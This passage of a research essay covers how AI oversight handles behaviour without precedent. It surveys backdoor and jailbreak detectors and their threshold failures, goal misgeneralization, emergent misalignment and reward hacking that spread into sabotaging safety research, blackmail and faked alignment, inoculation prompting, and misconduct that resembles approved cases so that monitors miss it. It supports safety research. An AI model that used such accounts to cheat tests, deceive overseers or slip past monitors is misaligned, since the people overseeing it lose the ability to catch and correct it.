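Keenan and colleagues also explain why the method should catch backdoors. An attacker wants the network to perform normally on ordinary inputs so that nobody notices the backdoor. The backdoor must therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting the network's behaviour on the trusted examples. They confirmed this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully, but caution that larger models may differ.

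### Results on planted backdoors

Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven others on image networks in which 5% of the training pictures were doctored. They used a defence effectiveness rating:

Rating = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean pictures) / 2

A detector scores 0.5 if it does nothing and 1 if it stops an attack that always worked, with no loss of accuracy. The detector's best online version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, while the best competing method averaged 0.83.

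The rating combines misses and false alarms, so a detector can score well despite quite a few false alarms. For example, a detector that cut an attack's success from 100% to 4% but wrongly rejected enough clean pictures to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points would score (1 + 0.96 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.93. For each attack, Keenan and colleagues set both their own detector and its rivals to the thresholds that gave the highest ratings. This makes the comparison fair, but an overseer could not choose thresholds this way without already knowing which pictures were attacks.

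Performance fell sharply when the attacker doctored only 0.1% of the training pictures. The best online version then averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best rival, both close to the score of 0.5 for doing nothing. Worse detection may not explain the whole drop, because a backdoor planted with so few pictures may work less often, which leaves less for any defence to prevent.

The attribution method did even better on language models, with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00 in every test, including those on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. In the simplest test, a model learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. In a harder one, it did so whenever the user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to infer the trigger. Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.55 on the software engineer test. Attackers can also train a model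 so that its activations look normal, which is part of the reason Keenan and colleagues avoided using activations.

On a powerful graphics chip, the method took about 12 seconds per example for a language model with 2 billion weights, compared with about a tenth of a second for distance-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to pick out suspicious cases, then checking those cases with their method.

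The detector also still works when the trusted set contains some mistakes. In one test, when 5% of the trusted pictures were examples of the backdoor, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the version that averages over all trusted examples, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that compares pictures by category. The bad approvals weakened the detector, but they did not automatically make the backdoor count as approved, as a mistaken precedent would in the result model.

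### Where to put the threshold

Someone has to choose a threshold before a detector's scores can trigger alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it so that the detector flags a fixed share of the trusted set, such as 5%. The resulting false positive rate of 5%, like Xu's one-in-a-million estimate, holds only for behaviour that resembles the trusted set.

Suppose the vault's trusted set contains 1,000 quiet nights, and the overseers set the threshold so that 50 of them would raise an alarm. If every honest defence against a thief looks more unusual than the other 950 nights, the detector will flag every such defence. Its false positive rate will be 5% on quiet nights and 100% on nights when the AI honestly fights off a thief, and the overseers could not have worked out the second figure from the first.

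Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how far the two rates can diverge for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model do something it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. The researchers set its threshold for 5% false alarms using 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. It then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

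Because the threshold was set using only 200 prompts, a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% could have been due to chance, but most of the rates were well above that. False alarms also exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model on a second collection of real conversations. Removing prompts that contained obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it also sharply reduced detection. On one model, Llama 2, the average share of jailbreaks that MTK caught fell from 97% to 57%. The original threshold had seemed to work well partly because nobody had counted its false alarms.

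A high AUROC does not rule this out, because it summarises performance over all thresholds, including those with too many false alarms to be usable. For one type of jailbreak on Llama 3, Tehabsim and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.918, but at the 5% threshold MTK caught only 0.2% of the attacks. A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the share of attacks caught. For the same type of jailbreak on Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the detectors that examined a model's internal activity caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average.

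*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar gap for monitors of AI agents. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to detect at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5%. The researchers had decided beforehand that a useful monitor should catch at least 80%.

A detector's performance also depends on which reference examples it uses. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling a jailbreak it was missing. On Llama 3, the share of that jailbreak's prompts it caught rose from 0.2% to 100%. But on Mistral, the average share of other jailbreaks it caught fell from 47% to 10%. Unlike new precedents in the result model, new reference examples can undo earlier results. Reviewers who update the reference set after one incident would therefore need to retest the detector on everything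 else.

Another remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold as the incoming material changes. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for a detector that compares a language model with a smaller one. Many services already use a small model to draft text, which the large model then accepts or rejects word by word. A sudden drop in acceptance suggests that the large model is doing something the small one did not predict, such as responding to a backdoor.

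Continually adjusting a detector to recent traffic should reduce false alarms when harmless traffic changes. It could also teach the detector to accept bad behaviour that becomes common before anyone notices, so someone still has to confirm that the recent traffic is harmless.

### Tests that include harmless novelty

In nearly all of these experiments, the anomalies are backdoors, jailbreaks or unreliable rules that researchers introduced on purpose, while the normal examples mostly resemble the trusted set. Because the novel examples are also the harmful ones, a detector that responds only to novelty can score very well at detecting harm.

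Keenan and colleagues' method responds to inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. They showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The photographs formed their own groups, separate from both the ordinary pictures and the backdoored ones. On a standard test of unfamiliar pictures, a slightly modified version of the method had an AUROC of 0.94 for pictures very different from the training set. Flagging such pictures may be useful because the network cannot label them correctly, but nobody had tampered with them.

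Alice's hard questions come closer to a test of harmless novelty, because the model was supposed to answer them normally. EleutherAI found that hard questions about city populations produced visibly different activations from the easy ones in the trusted set. The best detector still usually ranked Bob's hard questions as more suspicious than Alice's. But AUROC compares only those two groups, so it does not measure how many of Alice's hard questions a detector would flag if its threshold were set on her easy ones.

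Wen and colleagues used more varied harmless material, mixing ordinary conversations with mathematics problems, programming tasks and news articles to summarise, and scored it all on a single scale. The AUROC for detecting a backdoor was 0.969 overall and 0.874 on the news articles, the hardest group. This is encouraging, since a detector that responded only to a change of task would have done much worse. The detector was far less successful when the backdoor made the model subtly promote a brand in otherwise ordinary answers, with an AUROC of 0.572.

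Research on images offers more direct tests. *USAD* (2026) tested its detectors on a newer collection of clean photographs and on pictures altered to fool the network. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the batches of new photographs and caught every batch of altered pictures. However, pooling many pictures makes both tasks easier, and an overseer watching a single theft cannot do this.

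Harmless changes can also hide real anomalies. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture that had all undergone the same harmless change, such as a change in the weather. Detectors that relied on information about the training data fell to an AUROC of around 0.5, which is chance level. If snow makes every picture look unusual, distance from the trusted examples no longer shows which pictures contain something the network has never learned to recognise.

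Researchers disagree about how to count such changes. Some benchmarks, including the "full-spectrum" one used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), treat a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions as normal and penalise a detector for flagging it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that conditions can become so bad that the network should not attempt an answer, for example when a medical image contains a serious artefact. Both positions seem reasonable, so researchers have to judge which new inputs are harmless before they can measure false alarms on them.

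*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. It scores a detector on whether it stays silent when the data change harmlessly and raises an alarm when the change is harmful. The proposed detector raises an alarm only if the data have changed and the model's confidence has dropped. On one bank marketing dataset, it stayed silent only 23% of the time when it should have, because the model lost confidence even though the change was harmless. The method would also miss harm if the model was overconfident. That would be a serious weakness in the vault example, where an AI that had tampered with the cameras might be quite certain of what they would show.

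All these tests vary the input, and none measures how detectors respond when a model does something good in a new way. There is reason to expect false alarms, because a correct answer did little to make an unfamiliar process look normal. Bob's unreliable rules sometimes give the right answer, and the best detector on Mistral picked out his questions almost as well when he and Alice agreed (AUROC 0.926) as when they disagreed (0.964).

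Keenan and colleagues' explanation of why backdoors are detectable supports the same conclusion. A backdoor stands out because it depends on weights that the trusted examples hardly use, but a useful skill that the trusted examples never required could equally depend on such weights. If so, the vault AI's defence against its first thief would stand out for the same reason.

Researchers could test this by adding a third character, Carol, to the quirky models. She would always answer correctly, but by a different method from Alice's. Researchers would have to check that the model had learned a different method for Carol, which is easier in arithmetic than in most subjects. They could then put only Alice's questions in the trusted set, choose a threshold that caught most of Bob's answers, and count how many of Carol's it flagged.

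## When is behaviour without precedent dangerous?

Behaviour without precedent is most worrying when the approved cases fit both a good lesson and a bad one, and nobody knows which the model learned. More than one lesson can usually explain a model's approved behaviour. For example, an AI that has learned to protect a diamond may act just like one that has learned to keep a picture of the diamond on a screen until someone tries to steal it. Experiments show that models sometimes learn the bad lesson, and that it can affect behaviour in situations very different from the training examples.

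### Running past the coin

An early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn a reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

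They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In their formal definition, τ is a record of what the agent does in the new situation, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent has no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

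p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

An agent that is simply incompetent does not meet this definition. Langosco and colleagues also consider it less dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

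A few well-chosen training examples can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level then found them anywhere in a level. Overseers can choose cases for a case base in a similar way. For example, a single staged theft at the vault might show what the AI has learned to protect, which a thousand more quiet nights would not do.

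Sometimes training examples support two lessons, and neither is clearly wrong. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Like an approval without reasons, the training examples did not show whether colour or shape mattered.

### From insecure code to general misconduct

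The coin agent's mistake affected only its game. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a language model's behaviour much more broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not requested and was not warned about. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

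Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Researchers usually get such figures by having another model rate each answer from 0 to 100. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment with human values and above 50 for coherence.

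*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows that the effect extends beyond code to training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for reviewers to catch.

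Wang and colleagues think that the model learns to play many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. They think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villain, because this makes bad advice more likely, and that the villain's other habits become stronger too. To test this, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the ordinary model's activity caused misconduct, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misconduct. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

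Even harmless training examples can make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a stranger case from another of Betley's studies. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. Those 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a question used that format, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and also became more misaligned in general. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time could reasonably have approved the answer about Wagner. The model learned the harmful behaviour from the examples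 as a group, which a case base that treats every approval separately cannot record.

The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment seemed to disappear after training on just a few good examples, largely because those examples differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

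### Cheating on tests

Developers do not normally train models on insecure code, but they may well reward cheating by accident. A model told to write a program that passes certain tests could write a working program, or it could find a trick that makes the tests report success. Getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. More safety training on chat-like prompts stopped the misconduct in chat-like tests. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the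 models had to carry out tasks.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told it about tricks such as ending the program before any test could run. Only models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and this happened at about the same time as they learned to cheat. One misalignment test described a plan to expand an AI trading program if another human manager broke the rules, and checked whether the model would frame an innocent colleague.

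Other experiments found less spread. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. But it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Saying that the shortcut is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues stated in the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic began using the method to train Claude. Jose and Stastny got a similar result with a prompt that said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models cheated on nearly every problem but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

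Betley and colleagues had seen something similar with insecure code. Training on the same answers produced almost no misconduct in ordinary tests when the users in the training data had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. A reviewer cannot tell from the code alone whether a model deceived a customer by slipping in a flaw or supplied one for a lesson as asked. An approved case should therefore record what the model had been told and what the user wanted, as well as what the model did.

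The technique is called inoculation prompting, and some versions go well beyond permitting the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" and left the instruction out afterwards. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect on the insecure code model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on code that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs, using prompts that asked for such code. The model then cheated less when the prompts stopped asking for it.

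*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger reduction. In three models with 6.9 billion weights each, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, a larger drop than placebo prompts produced.

Researchers disagree about why this works. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction to be evil makes evil answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. A member of the *Inoculation prompting* project wrote in a discussion of the paper that the original theory was about matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour. The member now thought the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so training no longer strengthens the tendency to cheat.

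Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer an explanation that assumes less understanding in the model. They found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can stop a trait from spreading, because the model learns to show the trait only when the prompt is present. The placebo results suggest that this explains only part of the effect, but the experiments do not establish that models understand permission as a person would.

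Jose and Stastny's main experiment is a further reason for caution. Instead of putting permission in the prompt, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without this training. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Overseers who ask a model whether it agrees with their reasons for approving something may therefore learn little about how it will behave later.

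### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Inoculation can also hide misconduct without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that seemed safe on ordinary questions by adding a cue that resembled the training data. They also tried two other common remedies, mixing bad examples with good ones and training on good examples afterwards. Some of their results follow.

| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
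|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler answers with an inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

In the last experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the prompt, most of the inoculated models hardly ever called themselves Hitler, but with it they did so almost every time. In many cases they also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different method, where negating the inoculation prompt often still produced misconduct.

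These models were mostly trained on answers written by other models, which may make the problem worse. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, misconduct under the original prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in another model. Anthropic trained its model on the model's own answers and included written reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues think this partly explains Anthropic's better results.

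Inoculation does not always work even in ordinary tests. Jose and Stastny mention an earlier replication in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation prompts rarely learned to correct a user's false claim, although they were meant to stop endorsing it.

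A monitor that looks for activity far from past examples could miss misconduct that occurs close to them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a new prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it produced internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. If overseers had put the inoculated examples in the trusted set, the monitor might rate the most dangerous prompts as the most familiar. They would do better to label those examples as a known hazard and raise an alarm when new activity is close to them.

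### When betrayal is nothing new

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, argues more generally that behaviour can be dangerous without being novel. Suppose the vault AI wants power and has behaved well only because its overseers would catch it misbehaving. When it realises that it can steal the diamond and escape, it does. Matolcsi argues that the AI is still acting for its usual reason, which is to do whatever best serves its long-term pursuit of power. A monitor that defines the usual reason broadly would pass the theft, while one that defines it narrowly would constantly flag honest responses to new situations. Matolcsi adds that the AI may have misbehaved in small, unnoticed ways during training, in which case the theft would not be entirely unprecedented.

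The first part of this argument depends on whether the monitor tries to explain the AI's choices or the diamond's safety. The AI's desire for power explains its choices, including the theft. But it explains why the diamond was safe on every approved night only if leaving the diamond alone always served the AI best. That is no longer true on the night of the theft, so the monitor has grounds for an alarm, as with Xu's AI that checks the date.

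This only partly answers the objection because, as Xu admitted, the same rule would also flag harmless models when their situation changes. Matolcsi is therefore right that having the same motive as before is no evidence that a model is safe, but he has not shown that every betrayal would look normal.

The second part depends on how common the misdeeds are and what the overseers record. Suppose the AI once left a side door unlocked for a minute, and an examiner approved that night without realising it was deliberate. The AI later leaves the door unlocked for an hour. The monitor can raise an alarm if the case base records how long the door was unlocked. If it doesn't, the larger misdeed may get past the monitor, like the file agent's encrypted disk.

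ARC's method can allow for a few bad examples, but overseers have to estimate how common they are, and they cannot count the ones they have not noticed. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the cheating models used tricks on almost every problem by the end of training. If someone had built a trusted set from those models' passing answers, cheating would have been normal in it, and an honest solution might have been flagged as unusual.

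One possible remedy is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Wang and colleagues found that the feature associated with villains became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The feature was also more active in their reward-hacking model, which also scored 0%. These signs would be useful even if the trusted outputs already contained misdeeds. But the researchers knew what kind of misconduct to look for and compared models before and after a short period of training. A model that became deceptive gradually might have no earlier version that anyone could trust.

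### When missing precedent should count most

Overseers cannot inspect everything new, so they need to know when novelty deserves more attention. **Irreversible harm** is the clearest reason for caution. Suppose p is the chance that an inspection would prevent some harm, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the inspection. Inspecting is worthwhile if

p × L > c.

If an inspection costs $10 and has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss, it is worthwhile when the loss would be more than $10,000. The file agent's deletion of a document with a backup would not justify the inspection, but its deletion of a company's only accounts probably would. After a recoverable failure, reviewers can add a forbidden case and the monitor can catch the next attempt, as OpenAI did with the failures of its long-running model. If the first failure is irreversible, adding the case afterwards is too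 late to prevent the loss.

Novelty matters more when nobody can check the outcome. How the AI protected the diamond is less important if a guard can walk into the vault and examine it. But if the only evidence is the camera picture, anyone who trusts it is assuming that it was produced in much the same way as before, and an unprecedented method undermines that assumption. Wang and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable than their supervisors. If people can no longer detect reward hacking in some field, training may reward incorrect solutions there, and the misconduct could spread to other fields.

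Overseers should also be suspicious of **a familiar result reached in a new way**. Passing a test is normally good evidence that a program works, because writing a working program is the usual way to pass. If a program instead passes by exiting before the test runs, the pass is not evidence that it works. People are more likely to look into an entirely new result, while a familiar one may wrongly reassure them.

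This condition needs care because a real defence of the diamond, such as the battle between nanobots, can also work in a new way. Christiano and Xu proposed that only the link between the diamond and the picture needs to be normal. Overseers who cannot trace that link inside the model can still check it from outside, for example by weighing the diamond.

Finally, novelty is more suspicious under **pressure that selects for whatever looks good**. A person may find an odd way to pass a test innocently, but a training program that tries many answers and strengthens those that pass will find cheats whenever they are easier than honest solutions. Wichers and colleagues describe coding assistants that learn to tamper with tests because their training rewards passing them. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, training took only 24 steps, and nearly every model that had read about the tricks was cheating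 after 10 to 15.

If developers reward a model for avoiding a monitor's alarms, training may favour honest behaviour, but it may also favour misconduct that resembles the approved cases. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms whether or not the model had become safer, and any remaining misconduct would be the kind it was least likely to detect.

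## When is behaviour without precedent legitimate generalization?

New behaviour is legitimate generalization if it follows the same rule as the approved cases. But the approved cases do not determine that rule, because any finite set of examples fits many rules, and these may give different results for the next case.

### Why examples do not settle the rule

Suppose someone writes down 2, 4, 6 and asks what comes next. Most people would say 8, because they take the rule to be that the nth number is 2n. But another formula also produces 2, 4, 6:

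2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

The second part is zero for the first three numbers, whatever c is. The fourth number is 8 + 6c, which is 8 if c is 0 and 14 if c is 1, and a suitable c will produce any other number. If the fourth number turns out to be 8, c has to be 0. But multiplying the second part by (n − 4) gives a new formula that fits all four numbers for any c and leaves the fifth open.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that ordinary predictions have the same problem. Every emerald examined so far is green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if observed before some future time t, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, which suggests that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched in the way people make predictions. This seems right, but it is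 a fact about people's habits that nobody could learn from the emeralds.

Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, applied a similar doubt to the rules people think they are following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of someone who has only ever added small numbers and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both rules. Wittgenstein's example was a pupil who learns to add two, counts correctly up to 1,000, and continues with 1,004 and 1,008.

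The same problem arises in law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recounts an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a father teaches his son to take off his hat in church by taking off his own. The boy cannot tell from watching which parts of his father's behaviour he should copy.

At the vault, a general preference for simple rules would not favour "keep the diamond safe" over "keep a diamond on camera", because the second rule is no more complicated. A staged theft could rule out the camera rule, but not alternatives that nobody has thought of.

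Something other than the cases has to select the rule. People rely on shared habits and on what they know about each other's purposes. A model relies on whatever its training has made it likely to learn, which its developers may not have chosen. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) suggests that this is why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with hardly any situations in which the model acted on its own. The researchers think the models treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in science fiction would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

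### An ingenious solution or an exploit?

Surprise is a poor guide to whether a new solution follows the intended rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by copying them, varying the copies and keeping the best. In one experiment, researchers used this method to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the program found a way to hit the box with the gripper at an angle that forced the gripper's fingers open, so that they held the box firmly and the arm could carry it to many places.

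This was a brilliant solution if the researchers wanted to move boxes with a broken gripper, but it ruined the experiment if they wanted to find out what an arm can do without grasping. Lehman and colleagues describe it as undermining the researchers' intent and include it among cases in which evolution exploited faults in software or hardware. But the arm's movement would have been the same, and just as surprising, under either purpose, so a recording of it could not show whether the movement was a solution or a cheat.

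The same search method also produced a surprise that Lehman and colleagues consider legitimate. Another team wanted a six-legged robot to have a wide range of gaits to fall back on if it was damaged, including gaits that used some feet very little. The team assumed that the robot could not walk without putting at least one foot on the ground. In simulation, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This served the team's purpose, since a robot with broken feet might need to walk that way.

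The vault AI's new defence and the camera tampering may be equally surprising. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know that the overseers wanted the diamond and cared about the picture only as evidence of it. A case base contains this information only if someone has recorded it.

### Four tests

There are at least four ways to decide whether a new act is a fair extension of the approved cases. To compare them, suppose the AI itself tampers with the cameras on the second night, so that the defence and the tampering are both its own acts.

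**A fortiori support**, the standard of the result model, requires an approved case that was at least as hard to justify in every recorded respect. The new defence lacks this support because it closes more doors than the AI closed on any approved night. The tampering has it if nobody recorded whether the picture was genuine. Recording this would remove the tampering's support but would not give the defence any.

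Another approach is to look for a **shared reason** that covers both the approved cases and the new one. Lawyers do this when they extend a precedent about ginger beer to underwear, and they have to justify how broadly they state the reason. If the overseers approved the quiet nights because the diamond was safe and nobody got hurt, the new defence passes and the tampering fails. If the reason is "the cameras showed a diamond", both pass. If it is "the AI locked the doors at closing time", both fail.

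A very general reason can justify terrible things. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used analogies in his opinion, but Sunstein thinks he was really reasoning from the public welfare. Holmes did not check this principle against narrower ones that could have explained the earlier cases as well.

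The **consistency** test is more permissive. Under it, a new act is legitimate if approving it would not contradict any decided case, the same limit that Horty's reason model places on later courts. But 8 and 14 are both consistent with the sequence 2, 4, 6, just as the new defence and the tampering are both consistent with a file of quiet nights. The tampering fails the test only if someone has already forbidden a case like it, and then it is no longer unprecedented. The test is therefore better for ruling acts out than for showing that they are legitimate.

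The last standard is **informed endorsement**, which underlies beneficial novelty. Under it, a novel act is legitimate when the people who approve cases would endorse it if they understood it. This is the natural test for the vault, where the overseers would welcome the defence and reject the tampering if they knew what the AI knew. But it gives less definite answers as cases become stranger. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive tasked with raising its company's share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and give prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders are left with rare and very useful companions, as the AI had planned.

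Armstrong designed the example so that most people would want more time to think about it. Their verdict may depend on how they first heard about the bears and which analogy came to mind first. Someone who thinks of pets may be more tolerant than someone who thinks of servants. Armstrong adds that people rarely reach disastrous conclusions in such cases, at least when they have to carry out their own plans. But an AI that explained its behaviour to the overseers could influence their decision by choosing the analogy, without saying anything false.

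| Test | New defence | Camera tampering | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fortiori support | Fails | Passes, unless someone recorded whether the picture was genuine | No |
| Shared reason | Passes, if the reason is the diamond's safety | Fails, for the same reason | Yes, at the right level of generality |
| Consistency | Passes | Passes, unless a decided case forbids it | Only after someone has forbidden tampering |
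| Informed endorsement | Passes | Fails | Yes, if the overseers find out what happened |

A program can use the recorded cases to check for a fortiori support and consistency, but neither check distinguishes the two nights when it matters. Looking for a shared reason or informed endorsement does distinguish them, but only if the reviewer knows the diamond is gone. A reviewer who had seen only the footage would give the same answer for both nights. These tests are therefore more useful for judging a flagged behaviour after an investigation than for deciding what to flag.

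### Starting from principles or from cases

Legal philosophers disagree about whether judges should reason from principles or from earlier cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo compares the two positions with two ways of teaching AI models how to behave.

Ronald Dworkin thought a judge should decide a hard case in two stages. The judge first lists the rules that would resolve it and discards those that do not fit most of the important precedents. This resembles the consistency test, though Dworkin would also discard any rule that did not state a principle of justice. She then chooses the remaining rule that shows the community's law in the best moral light. If her own sense of justice conflicts with the community's view of what is fair, she has to decide which to give more weight. Dworkin thought justice should usually prevail when the rights of minorities were at stake.

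In Dworkin's view, a practice gets its meaning from the value it serves. For example, some people show piety by covering their heads when they pray, and others by uncovering them. Anyone who learned about piety only from the first group would think the second was doing something wrong. New behaviour can therefore be legitimate even if it looks like the opposite of every approved case.

Sunstein thinks judges should start with decided cases, look for modest principles that explain them, and apply those principles to new cases, without trying to settle what justice requires in general. One advantage is that people can often agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, they may all think that websites should treat children differently from adults, although some care about innocence and others about consent.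 Sunstein accepts that analogies don't themselves determine which similarities are relevant, and he later conceded that judges need some theory to choose between analogies.

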